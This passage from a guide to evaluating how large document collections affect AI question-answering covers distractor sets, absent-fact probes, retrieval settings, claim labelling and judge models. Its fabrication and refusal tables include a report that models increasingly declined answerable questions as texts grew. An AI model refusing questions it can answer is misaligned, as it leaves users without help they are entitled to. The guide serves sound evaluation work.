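| "Neutral" and "Few similar" | The first distractors |
| "Few similar" and "All similar" | Further distractors |
| "Neutral" and "Unlabelled draft" | One rival statement |
| "Unlabelled draft" and "Labelled draft" | Information about which figure to believe |

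"Evidence only" shows whether the model can answer the question at all. If it can't, its errors on the larger sets tell us little about the effect of the collection. "Neutral" differs from "Evidence only" in both the number of documents and their total length, so comparing these two sets can't separate the effect of number from that of length.

The two draft sets need different answer keys. With the labelled draft, the correct answer is still a fall from 46 to 29. With the unlabelled draft, nothing shows whether 29 or 38 is right for 2023, so a good answer gives both figures and says the documents disagree. The draft and the inspection report should have the same style of title and heading. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that when two texts disagreed, the description of their sources influenced Gemma 4's answer about four times as much as their order did. The influence of order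 varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headings and how much text the two documents shared.

The tester should also check that the added documents don't contain the answer. Repantis and colleagues removed passages that contained the exact answer, while Gao and colleagues used a model to look for paraphrases as well. The tester can search the infection reports for "Northfield" and for phrases such as "the city's teaching hospital", then read the matches. The tester can also run the question on the neutral documents without the two reports. If the model still answers correctly, it either found the figures in another document or learned them in training. This run also shows whether the model makes up a figure or declines to answer when the evidence is missing.

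The longest sets contain 600,000 tokens. If they don't fit in the context window, the tester can shorten the neutral text, as long as "Long neutral" and "Split neutral" still contain exactly the same words.

If the tool uses retrieval, the search will probably skip the council minutes, so the neutral sets may all give similar results. The other infection reports can take the place of the Northfield ones in the search results, and splitting a file can change how the software divides it into chunks. The tester should therefore check whether both Northfield figures reached the model before treating a wrong answer as a failure to read them.

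## Measuring how errors change as the collection grows

The eight sets show what causes errors on one question. To estimate how many errors to expect from a collection of a given size, the tester needs more sizes and more kinds of question. The tester can use a series of nested sets, from small to large. With documents of 3,000 tokens, sets of 10, 50, 150 and 300 documents contain 30,000, 150,000, 450,000 and 900,000 tokens. One set should match the largest collection the user plans to supply, because some models suddenly get much worse near the end of their context window.

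### Three kinds of question on every rung

The answer to a question may be in one document, require several documents, or be absent from all of them. Questions with absent answers, called absent-fact probes, show whether the model makes things up.

| Kind | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One document | How many infections did patients catch at Northfield Hospital in 2023? | 29 |
| Several documents | How many infections did patients catch at Northfield Hospital in 2019, 2021 and 2023 combined? | 110 |
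| Absent subject | How many infections did patients catch at Kingsmead Hospital in 2023? | No document mentions this hospital |
| Absent detail | How many infections did patients catch at Northfield Hospital in 2017? | No document gives this figure |

The model might wrongly answer the first absent-fact probe with a figure from another hospital and the second with a figure from another year. The tester should search the largest set to confirm that both facts are missing.

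The same questions should be asked at every collection size. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, drew new questions for each size but also repeated 20 fixed ones. On the new questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed to improve from 90% to 100% in one file format when the text grew from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. The fixed questions showed no such improvement, so the new questions at the larger size were probably easier.

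File format should also stay the same as the collection grows. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of Eliav's factual questions correctly when the facts were in plain text and 82% to 87% when they were in prose, a table, or text with headings and bullets. The best format varied by model.

The position of the evidence needs to vary even at the smallest collection size. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, found that six older models made less use of later sentences in contexts of only 50 sentences. The effect can be large at full length. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, scattered ten facts through a text of 272,000 tokens. GPT-5 mini found all ten when most were near the beginning and end, and none when they were clustered around the middle. They ran each arrangement only once, so the exact scores mean little.

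### Documents generated from known facts

Writing an answer key for real documents takes a long time, and a person can rarely be certain that a fact appears in none of 300 documents. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids both problems by creating the facts before the documents. Software fills a database with invented people, properties and contracts, and templates turn these records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. Queries to the database supply the questions and their answers. Roig calls this method RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating).

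The scoring is exact because the facts were in a database before the documents were written. To find how many leases a landlord has, the software counts rows in the database. For an absent-fact probe, it picks a plausible name that appears in none of the documents, so any specific answer about that person is a fabrication. The model also cannot have seen the documents in training. The same people appear across the three kinds of document, so questions can combine information from them.

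Generating a second collection also shows how much the results depend on the particular documents. Roig made four collections of about 128,000 tokens with the same settings. Accuracy varied across them by 1.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 4.5, and by 6.1 points for Granite 4 Small, a much weaker model.

Generated documents lack the scanning errors, inconsistent layouts, contradictions and specialist jargon of real ones, so Roig treats success on them as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. It may not even be necessary, because hundreds of documents made from a few templates resemble each other more than the files in most real collections do, and similar passages are a known cause of errors. A model could therefore do worse on the generated set than on the user's own files.

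A compromise is to put invented facts into real text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili added facts about the characters to novels by Balzac. A tester could add a few reports about an invented hospital to the real inspection reports. The tester would then know the exact answers about that hospital, and the surrounding text would be as messy as it will be in use.

### Fabrication from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

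Roig's first study tested 33 open-weight models, whose makers publish the learned parameters, on 110 documents (32,000 tokens). Of these models, 24 could also take 369 documents (128,000 tokens), and 11 could take 637 documents (200,000 tokens). Seven of the 11 fabricated less often on the longest set than on the shortest. Qwen3-Next-80B's fabrication rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2%.

The shortest set had only about 11 absent-fact probes, each asked eight times, and Roig suggests that this small number of probes explains the Qwen3-Next result. A further test in the same paper, with 600 probes, supports the explanation. Roig writes that this test used the 128,000-token documents, but the test's token count works out to about 27,500 per question, which fits the 32,000-token set.

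| Model | 32,000 tokens, 11 probes | 32,000 tokens, 600 probes | 200,000 tokens, 55 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 78.6% |

Qwen3-235B appears to improve as the collection grows when tested with fewer probes, but deteriorates when tested with more. Repeating 11 questions eight times gives 88 answers but still covers only 11 questions, so a tester with limited time should write more probes before adding repetitions.

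The larger successor, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. Its published rates are consistent with 126 probes on the shortest set and 233 on the longest. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The rates below are each model's lowest at any temperature, so a user who doesn't know the best setting should expect higher rates.

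| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all lengths | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, while every model tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated in at least 10% of cases. These figures cover different sets of models. Seven models had rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens, but only two of them could take 200,000, and GLM 4.5 could not. The median in the last row covers the same 11 models at every length. It hardly changed up to 128,000 tokens, then almost doubled at 200,000.

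The 10% floor is also uncertain. If repeated answers to a probe are mostly the same, the 95% interval for Qwen3 Next at 200,000 tokens is about 7% to 15%.

All 11 models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, though the increase ranged from less than 1 point to 62. GLM 4.7 fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, so a test that stopped there would have missed its increase. RIKER's longer sets also contain more documents and more lookalikes, so the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of length.

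Reading ability does not predict fabrication rates. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, but Llama fabricated answers to half of the questions about facts missing from the documents, while GLM did so for 3%. The two models would score about the same on a test without such questions.

### Questions that combine several documents

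As the collection grew, answers to questions that required combining documents got worse much faster than answers to single-document questions. The table averages the results of the 11 models that Roig's first study tested at every length.

| Kind of question | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 86% | 84% | 73% |
| Several documents | 85% | 60% | 44% |

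On the smallest set, 110 documents, the two kinds of question were equally hard for these models. Testing only at that size would miss the large difference between them at 637 documents.

The second study found the same pattern. Qwen3 Coder 480B still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens, while its accuracy on questions that required combining documents fell from 93% to 61%.

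Part of the fall may come from the questions themselves. The number of leases grew from 10 to 60 between the smallest and largest sets, so a question about all of a landlord's leases could involve more documents. Suppose a model reads each lease correctly 97% of the time and must read all *k* relevant leases correctly to answer the question. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.97<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 91% for 3 leases and 58% for 18. Accuracy drops by about a third even though the model reads each lease as well as before.

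A tester can use two questions to separate the effect of a larger collection from the effect of needing more reports. Northfield's total for 2019, 2021 and 2023 always requires three reports, so any decline in accuracy comes from the growing collection. "How many hospitals reported more than 40 infections in 2023?" requires more reports and a new answer key each time the collection grows. The second question is closer to what many users will ask.

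Some combining questions received no usable answer. At 200,000 tokens, between 12% and 37% of the responses from five of the 11 models ran on until the software cut them off, usually because the model was repeating itself. These failures need their own label because a user notices an endless response but may not notice a wrong total. In the second study, setting the temperature to zero, which is common advice for factual work, made endless responses more frequent. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, 2.6% of all responses ran on at a temperature of zero, compared with 0.05% at a temperature of one.

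### Refusals where other models fabricate

Eliav's results look very different from Roig's. In 5,760 responses to questions about facts missing from the text, none of the five models fabricated an answer. The test material, VeyraBench, describes 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and was also generated without a language model. The models answered questions at up to six text lengths, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens.

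However, the models increasingly declined to answer questions they could have answered. Some questions contained a false statement, such as "The star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide. Is that right?", when the text gave the width as 412 thousand. The models seldom agreed with the false figure, but as the text grew, they more often said they could not tell.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
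|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

Only the two Claude models reached 79% to 90%. A dash means that the text plus a safety margin would not fit in the model's context window.

These refusals make the result on fabrication harder to interpret. Declining is the correct response to an absent-fact probe, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on these probes. But on the rung where Claude Haiku declined 90% of the false-statement questions, it still answered most direct questions correctly in three of the four formats. Claude Sonnet 5 came closer to declining questions of every kind. At 512,000 tokens, in the format with headings and bullets, it got a third of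 the direct questions wrong, and three quarters of those errors were refusals.

Testers should pair each question about an absent fact with a question of the same form whose answer is in the documents, to check whether a model distinguishes the two or just declines most questions. Two models that each decline 95% of the absent-fact questions and answer the rest have the same 5% fabrication rate. If one declines 5% of the answerable questions and the other declines 90%, only the first distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

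There is also less evidence than the total of 5,760 responses suggests, because each rung had only 20 different probes, which Eliav repeated across formats, runs and models. If a model always responded to a probe in the same way, its true fabrication rate could still be as high as 16% even if it fabricated nothing on those 20 probes.

#### Models, instructions and probes

The choice of models probably explains some of the gap between Roig's and Eliav's results. Roig tested open-weight models available at the end of 2025, some of them very small, while Eliav tested three commercial models and two open-weight ones in July 2026. Newer models may have learned to decline more readily.

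But the models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated answers in another test. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili asked it and three other models about Balzac's novels with the added facts, using contexts from a tenth of each model's maximum length up to the full length. On average, Haiku handled 83% of the absent-fact questions correctly, compared with 100% in Eliav's test.

Their experiment also measured the effect of instructions. The ordinary prompt allowed the model to give the most logical answer that the text supported. The stricter prompt added that it should say when something was not mentioned, and ended with "Don't make it up." The results at each model's full length were:

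| Model and prompt | Stated facts found | Absent-fact questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, ordinary | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini, strict | 72% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary | 68% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strict | 67% | 77% |

The stricter prompt raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 17 points on questions about facts absent from the documents and lowered it by 17 points on questions about facts stated in them. It therefore increases the total number of correct responses only if more than half of the user's questions have no answer in the documents. A user who considers a fabrication worse than a refusal would prefer the stricter prompt even at a somewhat lower share of such questions. The same prompt did not improve Haiku's accuracy.

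These instructions had a larger effect on GPT-5 mini's fabrication than length did. With the ordinary prompt, its score on absent facts was 74% averaged over all lengths and 73% at full length. Roig's questions often prescribed the form of the answer, such as "Reply with only the number", which might encourage a model to give a number. Eliav does not report the wording of the instructions, so it is unknown how much of the difference they explain.

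The probes also differ. Roig asks about people who don't exist but whose names resemble those in the documents, or about an optional clause that one lease lacks and others have. In both cases, the model can mistake similar facts nearby for the answer. Eliav asks for a fact that the text never states about a real entry. Since all entries of one type list the same attributes, an attribute missing from one entry is probably missing from all of them, leaving no similar value to copy. If so, Eliav's probes were easier, and Roig's are the better guide to a collection of similar reports.

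A tester can check these explanations by giving one model both kinds of probe, each with and without permission to say that the documents don't contain the answer.

### Results for the leading models

The strongest commercial models of late 2026 find information in long texts far better than the models in Roig's studies did. In one OpenAI test, a model must find the response to one of eight similar requests hidden in a long conversation. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million.

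CodingFleet (2026), a company blog, lists scores for eight-request tests at a million tokens. GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.3%, though it scored 84.9% at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%. A new model can therefore do worse on very long inputs even if it is better in other ways, which is a reason to rerun the test on the largest collection when a product changes models.

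Tasks that combine information still get harder with length. In GraphWalks, the context is a long list of links between points in a network. According to figures from Anthropic's documentation, reproduced on the website Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when naming the points that link directly to a given one. When it had to follow links outwards from a starting point, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8's score on that task fell from 85.9 to 68.1 between the same two lengths.

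The gap Roig found between simple questions and questions that require combining information thus seems to persist in stronger models with longer texts. The lists of links are artificial, though, and high scores for finding facts in a text don't show how often a model invents facts that are missing from it. Llama 3.1 70B was good at finding facts but still failed half of the absent-fact probes.

### How many passages a search should return

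In a tool that uses retrieval, a larger collection makes the right passage harder to find, but the user or developer may be able to change how many passages the search returns. Returning more passages makes it more likely that the evidence is among them, but also adds competing text.

A correct answer requires two things: the search must include the evidence, and the model must then use it properly. Ignoring lucky guesses:

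Overall accuracy = share of questions with the evidence included × accuracy when it is included

Here is an invented example. The last two columns assume that the model never declines when it has the evidence.

| Passages | Evidence included | Accuracy when included | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers if the model declines after every miss | Wrong answers if it fabricates after every miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
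| 5 | 70% | 90% | 63% | 7% | 37% |
| 20 | 85% | 82% | 70% | 15% | 30% |
| 100 | 95% | 65% | 62% | 33% | 38% |

Twenty passages give the most correct answers. Going from 5 to 20 passages multiplies the chance of including the evidence by 1.21, which outweighs the loss in accuracy. Going from 20 to 100 multiplies it by only 1.12, which is too little to make up for the loss.

The best number of passages is different for a user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers. When the search misses the evidence, the question becomes an absent-fact probe, because nothing the model receives contains the answer. Supplying 5 passages leads to the fewest wrong answers if the model declines in such cases, while 20 is best if it always fabricates. The two settings produce the same number of wrong answers when the model fabricates after about 55% of misses. The fabrication rate from the ladder can therefore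 also help in choosing the search settings, provided the probes resemble real misses. In a real miss, the search still returns its closest matches even if none is relevant, so a question about Kingsmead will bring up infection reports from other hospitals.

The best number of passages to supply can change again as the collection grows. Suppose that with ten times as many documents, the search finds the evidence in only 50%, 70% and 90% of cases. If the model reads as well as before, overall accuracy becomes 45%, 57% and 59%, and 100 passages are now slightly better than 20. A setting that works best on a small collection may therefore be wrong for a large one.

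Experiments with retrieved passages support the decline in the third column of the table. Repantis and colleagues found that adding 19 similar passages more than halved Phi-2's accuracy, so returning 20 passages instead of one would improve accuracy only if it more than doubled the chance of including the evidence. Gao and colleagues found that the first few similar passages reduce accuracy the most, so the decline may be steeper at the start than in the invented example.

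A model that reads long contexts almost perfectly would change the result. If its accuracy were 95%, 94% and 92% with 5, 20 and 100 passages, overall accuracy would be 67%, 80% and 87% at the original inclusion rates. For such a model, returning many passages, or supplying all the documents when they fit, is likely to be better than a narrow search. Letting an agent search again after a miss can also raise the inclusion rate.

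A narrow search harms answers most when questions require combining documents, because the search has to find every necessary document. If it finds each of three necessary reports 85% of the time, independently, it finds all three only 61% of the time. The tester should therefore record, for each answer, how many of the necessary passages reached the model.

When a product doesn't show the retrieved passages, the tester can compare its answers with those the same model gives when it receives only the evidence documents. If accuracy is 95% with the evidence alone and 60% with a search over 300 documents, the search and the competing passages together lowered accuracy by 35 points, but the tester can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

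## Labelling the errors

A test with many cells produces hundreds of answers, and its error rates depend on what the checkers count as an error. Labelling an answer "right" or "wrong" is enough when the answer is a single number. A longer answer may contain twenty statements, one of them false, so the tester should label each statement separately and then label the answer as a whole.

### Splitting, tracing and labelling

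Before reading any answers, the tester lists what a full answer to the complete question must contain. Each answer then goes through three steps.

1. Split the answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be right or wrong on their own. "Infections fell from 46 to 29" contains two claims, one for each figure. The fall follows from the figures, so it doesn't count again.
2. Trace each claim to a passage, starting with the one the answer cites. If that passage doesn't support the claim, search the other documents for the names and numbers in it, and for other ways of wording it.
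3. Give the claim one label from the table. If two error labels fit, use the one that comes first.

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Supported | A passage states the claim, or the claim follows from it by simple arithmetic |
| Fabricated | The claim gives a fact, source or quotation that does not exist or is nowhere in the documents |
| Wrong value | The documents give a different number, date or name for the same thing |
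| Misattributed | The documents contain the statement, but the answer credits it to the wrong person or document, or to nobody |
| Unsupported interpretation | The claim characterises a document, or draws a conclusion from it, in a way the document does not justify |

The last two labels cover the attribution drift and editorialising seen in the TikTok test. Fabricated claims and wrong values are easy to confuse. If the documents give 29 infections for 2023 and the answer gives 39, the value is wrong. If the documents have no figure for 2017 and the answer supplies one, the figure is fabricated.

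The whole answer then gets three more labels: which required items it omits, whether it addresses the complete question, and whether the model answered, declined or asked for clarification. If a reply asks for clarification but also suggests an answer, Sadi and colleagues score the suggested answer. They count a reply as declined only if it commits to no answer.

### An invented answer

Suppose the complete question is "How did the number of infections that patients caught at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023, and what reasons do the documents give?" Three documents are relevant.

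| Document | Passage |
|---|---|
| 2019 inspection report | Patients caught 46 infections in the hospital this year. |
| 2023 inspection report | Patients caught 29 infections in the hospital this year. The infection-control nurse told us that the new sinks had probably helped. We did not examine the causes. |
| Board minutes, 2024 | The medical director put the fall in infections down to the closure of Ward 6. |

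The model answers: "Patients at Northfield Hospital caught 46 infections in 2019 and 39 in 2023. The inspectors found that new sinks had helped. A county review in 2022 also praised the sinks. The figures show that managers made infection control their top priority."

| Claim | What the documents contain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 46 infections in 2019 | The same figure | Supported |
| 39 infections in 2023 | 29 infections | Wrong value |
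| The inspectors found that new sinks had helped | The nurse's opinion, with a "probably" | Misattributed |
| A county review in 2022 praised the sinks | No such review | Fabricated |
| Managers made infection control their top priority | Nothing about the managers' priorities | Unsupported interpretation |

The answer addresses the whole question but omits the closure of Ward 6. Checking its five claims would not reveal the omission, because the answer has no sentence about the closure to trace.

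### Error rates from the same labels

Once every claim has a label, the tester can divide the number of errors by the number of claims, responses or attempted answers. In this invented example, which document set looks better depends on which of these the tester uses.

| | 10 documents | 300 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, including refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Attempted answers | 90 | 60 |
| Claims in those answers | 450 | 720 |
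| Wrong claims, of any kind | 36 | 36 |
| Answers with at least one wrong claim | 27 | 24 |
| **Wrong claims, share of all claims** | 8% | 5% |
| **Faulty answers, share of all responses** | 27% | 24% |
| **Faulty answers, share of attempted answers** | 30% | 40% |

With 300 documents, the model's error rate is lower per claim and per response but higher per attempted answer. The answers are longer, with 12 claims instead of 5, so each is more likely to contain an error even though a smaller share of its claims are wrong. The rate per response is lower partly because 40 of the responses are refusals, which contain no claims.

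The rate per claim shows how many corrections to expect, so it is the one needed by a user who plans to check every claim before using it. A user who will pass on whole answers needs the rate per attempted answer. This rate is the selective risk if one wrong claim makes an answer wrong. None of the three rates includes accurate answers about the wrong hospital.

### How often a model guesses when it doesn't know

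The best-known hallucination rate for current models uses a different denominator again. It comes from a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The present version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models answer each question once, without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as:

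Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which may be a small share of all questions.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest reasoning effort. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

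The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. A reader can work out the remaining rates for four models from this score and one other published figure. In the last column, only right and wrong answers count as attempts.

| Model and effort | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of attempted answers |
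|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. It answered more questions correctly, so its rate covers only the 21% it failed to get right, which are probably the hardest ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate also covers only the questions it failed to get right. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, so Astra must have got between 65% and 79% right, which means it answered between 12% and 21% of all questions wrongly.

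A low rate can also come from a model that knows little and usually declines. LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate in the test, 8%. Knowledge and guessing can also change separately. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and revised ambiguous or faulty ones.

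The settings matter as well. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high.

AA-Omniscience supplies no documents, so its rates don't predict how often a model will invent something about a user's files. Absent-fact probes measure that more directly. They also use the same unanswerable questions for every model, whereas the AA-Omniscience rate covers a different set of questions for each model.

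### Raters who agree and are both wrong

If two people who label the same answers often disagree, the definitions are unclear or the judgement is hard. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, though. If each of two raters marks a random 95% of claims as supported, without reading them, they will agree on about 90% of claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

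Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies that both had labelled. Chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, given how often each label occurred, so κ was 0.85, which most researchers would call very good.

Many of the labels were nevertheless wrong. Under the written rules, a reply that only asked for the missing information counted as declined, but the raters usually marked such replies as incorrect and marked a few as correct. Both raters labelled 19 of these replies, and they agreed on all 19 because both made the same mistake of marking them as incorrect.

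Before analysing the results, Sadi and colleagues checked the labels against the rules. With help from an AI model, they reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained wording typical of a refusal or a request for clarification. They relabelled 247 of these as "declined", including 238 replies to incomplete questions. Replies that offered a possible answer kept their labels.

Without the correction, the harm from missing information would have appeared about twice as large, in percentage points of selective risk. The models would have seemed to answer nearly every incomplete question and to get up to 68% of them wrong. With the corrected labels, they declined a third of these questions and got 52% of the rest wrong.

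Raters can also reach high agreement by applying a simpler rule. When the same raters judged how uncertain each reply sounded, κ was initially only 0.50, but it rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the replies again. Perfect agreement on a matter of tone suggests that they had begun to look for particular words. Such a rule would make the labels easy to repeat, but it could miss answers that readers find uncertain for other reasons.

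A tester can look for such problems in several ways.

- Have both raters label about 20 practice answers, discuss the disagreements, and rewrite the definitions before starting on fresh answers.
- Have one person split the answers into claims for both raters. Otherwise they will disagree about how many claims there are.
- Hide the question while the raters label claims. They need only the claims and the documents, and the wording would show which version of the question the model received. For the labels on the whole answer, show them the complete question.
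- Ask a third person to compare a sample from every label with the written definition, including answers on which the raters agreed.
- Search all the answers for phrases such as "could you provide more context" and check that their labels follow the rules.

### Errors that experts notice and miss

Raters can also miss an error altogether. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* shows which errors specialists look for without prompting. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and NASA built a question-answering tool with retrieval and Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. The team derived 20 kinds of error in seven categories from these comments. Ten more scientists then wrote another 120 questions about their own papers and tested the scheme.

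| Category | Example | Label in the procedure above |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | A largest difference of 16%, where the paper had 14% | Wrong value |
| Hallucination | A reference to table 19 in a paper with four tables | Fabricated |
| Incomplete answer | Four measurements of a microphone, without the calibration settings | Omission |
| Question interpretation | The properties of an optical part, when the question was how to make one | Off target |
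| Synthesis issue | A technique from one paper credited to an experiment in another | Misattributed |
| Formatting issue | The wrong symbol in an equation | Wrong value, if it changes the meaning |
| System failure | "Not provided in the paper", when a table on page 8 has the results | Declined, though the answer was there |

The scheme labels incorrect and incomplete answers separately because they need different remedies. A user can correct a wrong figure by checking it, but has to ask again for missing details. One of the experts worried most about omissions, because a reader who doesn't know the paper can't tell that the answer ignored a section.

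The ten scientists first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again with a checklist of 34 questions. All ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers before using the checklist, but only one noticed invented details in references. According to the paper's table, eight reported such details with the checklist, though the text names only five. Part of the gain may come from reading the answers a second time. The scientists found the checklist tiring, which is a reason to use few labels and look up references in a separate pass.

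The researchers also sorted all 188 questions into 11 types and counted the errors for each. The percentages below are shares of the errors, so they show what went wrong but don't measure how often errors occurred.

| Type of question | Questions | Notable shares of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Critical evaluation of the research | 29 | Incorrect 27%, incomplete 23%, hallucination 15% |
| Methods and how to improve them | 28 | Incorrect 33%, incomplete 26% |
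| Context and synthesis across papers | 25 | Hallucination 11% |
| Steps of a procedure | 9 | Incomplete 44%, synthesis 33% |
| Yes-or-no facts | 9 | Hallucination 14% |
| Future research | 8 | System failure 25% |
| Calculations | 5 | System failure 30% |

The researchers conclude that the tool did worst on interpretation and evaluation questions, because these types had the most errors. But they were also among the most common types, so the counts alone don't show that they were harder. The percentages for calculation and procedure questions are rough because there were only five and nine of them. The model is also old, and the tool passed it at most 60 sentences per question. The categories are still useful for a current model, but the tester has to measure their frequencies again.

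### When a model can do the checking

Labelling thousands of claims by hand takes weeks, so many researchers have a second model, called a judge, do it. The work is easiest to hand over when the judge has all the necessary information, such as one claim and the passage cited for it. Wen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for this task when they measured the citation precision of their research agents.

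The expert study suggests that software can look up references and page numbers, compare symbols with the source, and catch answers that say a passage doesn't exist when the search had found it. It also suggests that a person who knows the subject is needed to identify false technical explanations, missed main points, poor synthesis and misread questions. The researchers warn that a judge may overlook invented references, as their experts did. A tester can reduce this risk by asking the judge about one kind of error at a time.

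Earlier work that they cite had mixed results. In one study, a model's grades for written exam answers were close to those instructors gave. In another, automated evaluators struggled to detect hallucinations. Those judges were weaker than today's, but long answers remain difficult to judge because a judge's small mistakes add up. In one of Artificial Analysis's tests on long PDFs, a model grades answers against a list of criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. If there are 20 criteria and the judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that are met, a perfect answer will fail about a third of the time.

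Before relying on a judge, the tester should compare it with human labels and calculate two figures: *c*, the share of wrong claims that the judge flags, and *f*, the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. If the judge flags a share *J* of all claims, the true error rate is:

*e* = (*J* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

If a judge catches 80% of errors (*c*) and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims (*f*), and it flags 8.75% of all claims, the true error rate is 5%. More than half of the flagged claims are then sound, so someone should check each one before calling it an error.

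A judge that makes the same mistakes in every cell distorts the size of a difference between cells but not its direction. The direction can also be wrong if the judge gets worse under the same conditions as the model it is checking. In a hypothetical case, the judge has to search the whole collection for support and catches fewer errors when the collection is large.

| | 10 documents | 300 documents |
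|---|---|---|
| True error rate per claim | 5% | 8% |
| Wrong claims the judge flags | 80% | 50% |
| Sound claims the judge flags | 5% | 5% |
| Claims flagged in total | 8.8% | 8.6% |

The judge's labels show almost no change in the error rate, although the actual rate has risen by more than half. Giving the judge only the cited passage avoids much of this problem. The tester should still compare the judge's labels with human labels in every cell, using random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims.

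These samples need enough wrong claims to estimate the judge's catch rate. If 5% of claims are wrong, 200 randomly chosen claims will contain about ten errors, and a judge that catches eight of them could have a true catch rate from 49% to 94%. The tester can add more errors by altering a figure or a name in claims the raters marked as supported. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so the tester should report the catch rate for them separately.

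## Choosing the sample size and analysing the results

Once every answer has a label, the tester has to work out which differences between the cells could be due to chance. An invented test with 60 questions about hospital inspection reports illustrates the calculations. Each question has a complete, a broad and an incomplete version. The broad version asks about falls and medication errors as well as infections, and the incomplete one leaves out the hospital and the years. The tester asks the model each version three times with each nested set of 10, 100 and 300 documents. That gives 60 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,620 answers, or 180 in each of the nine cells.

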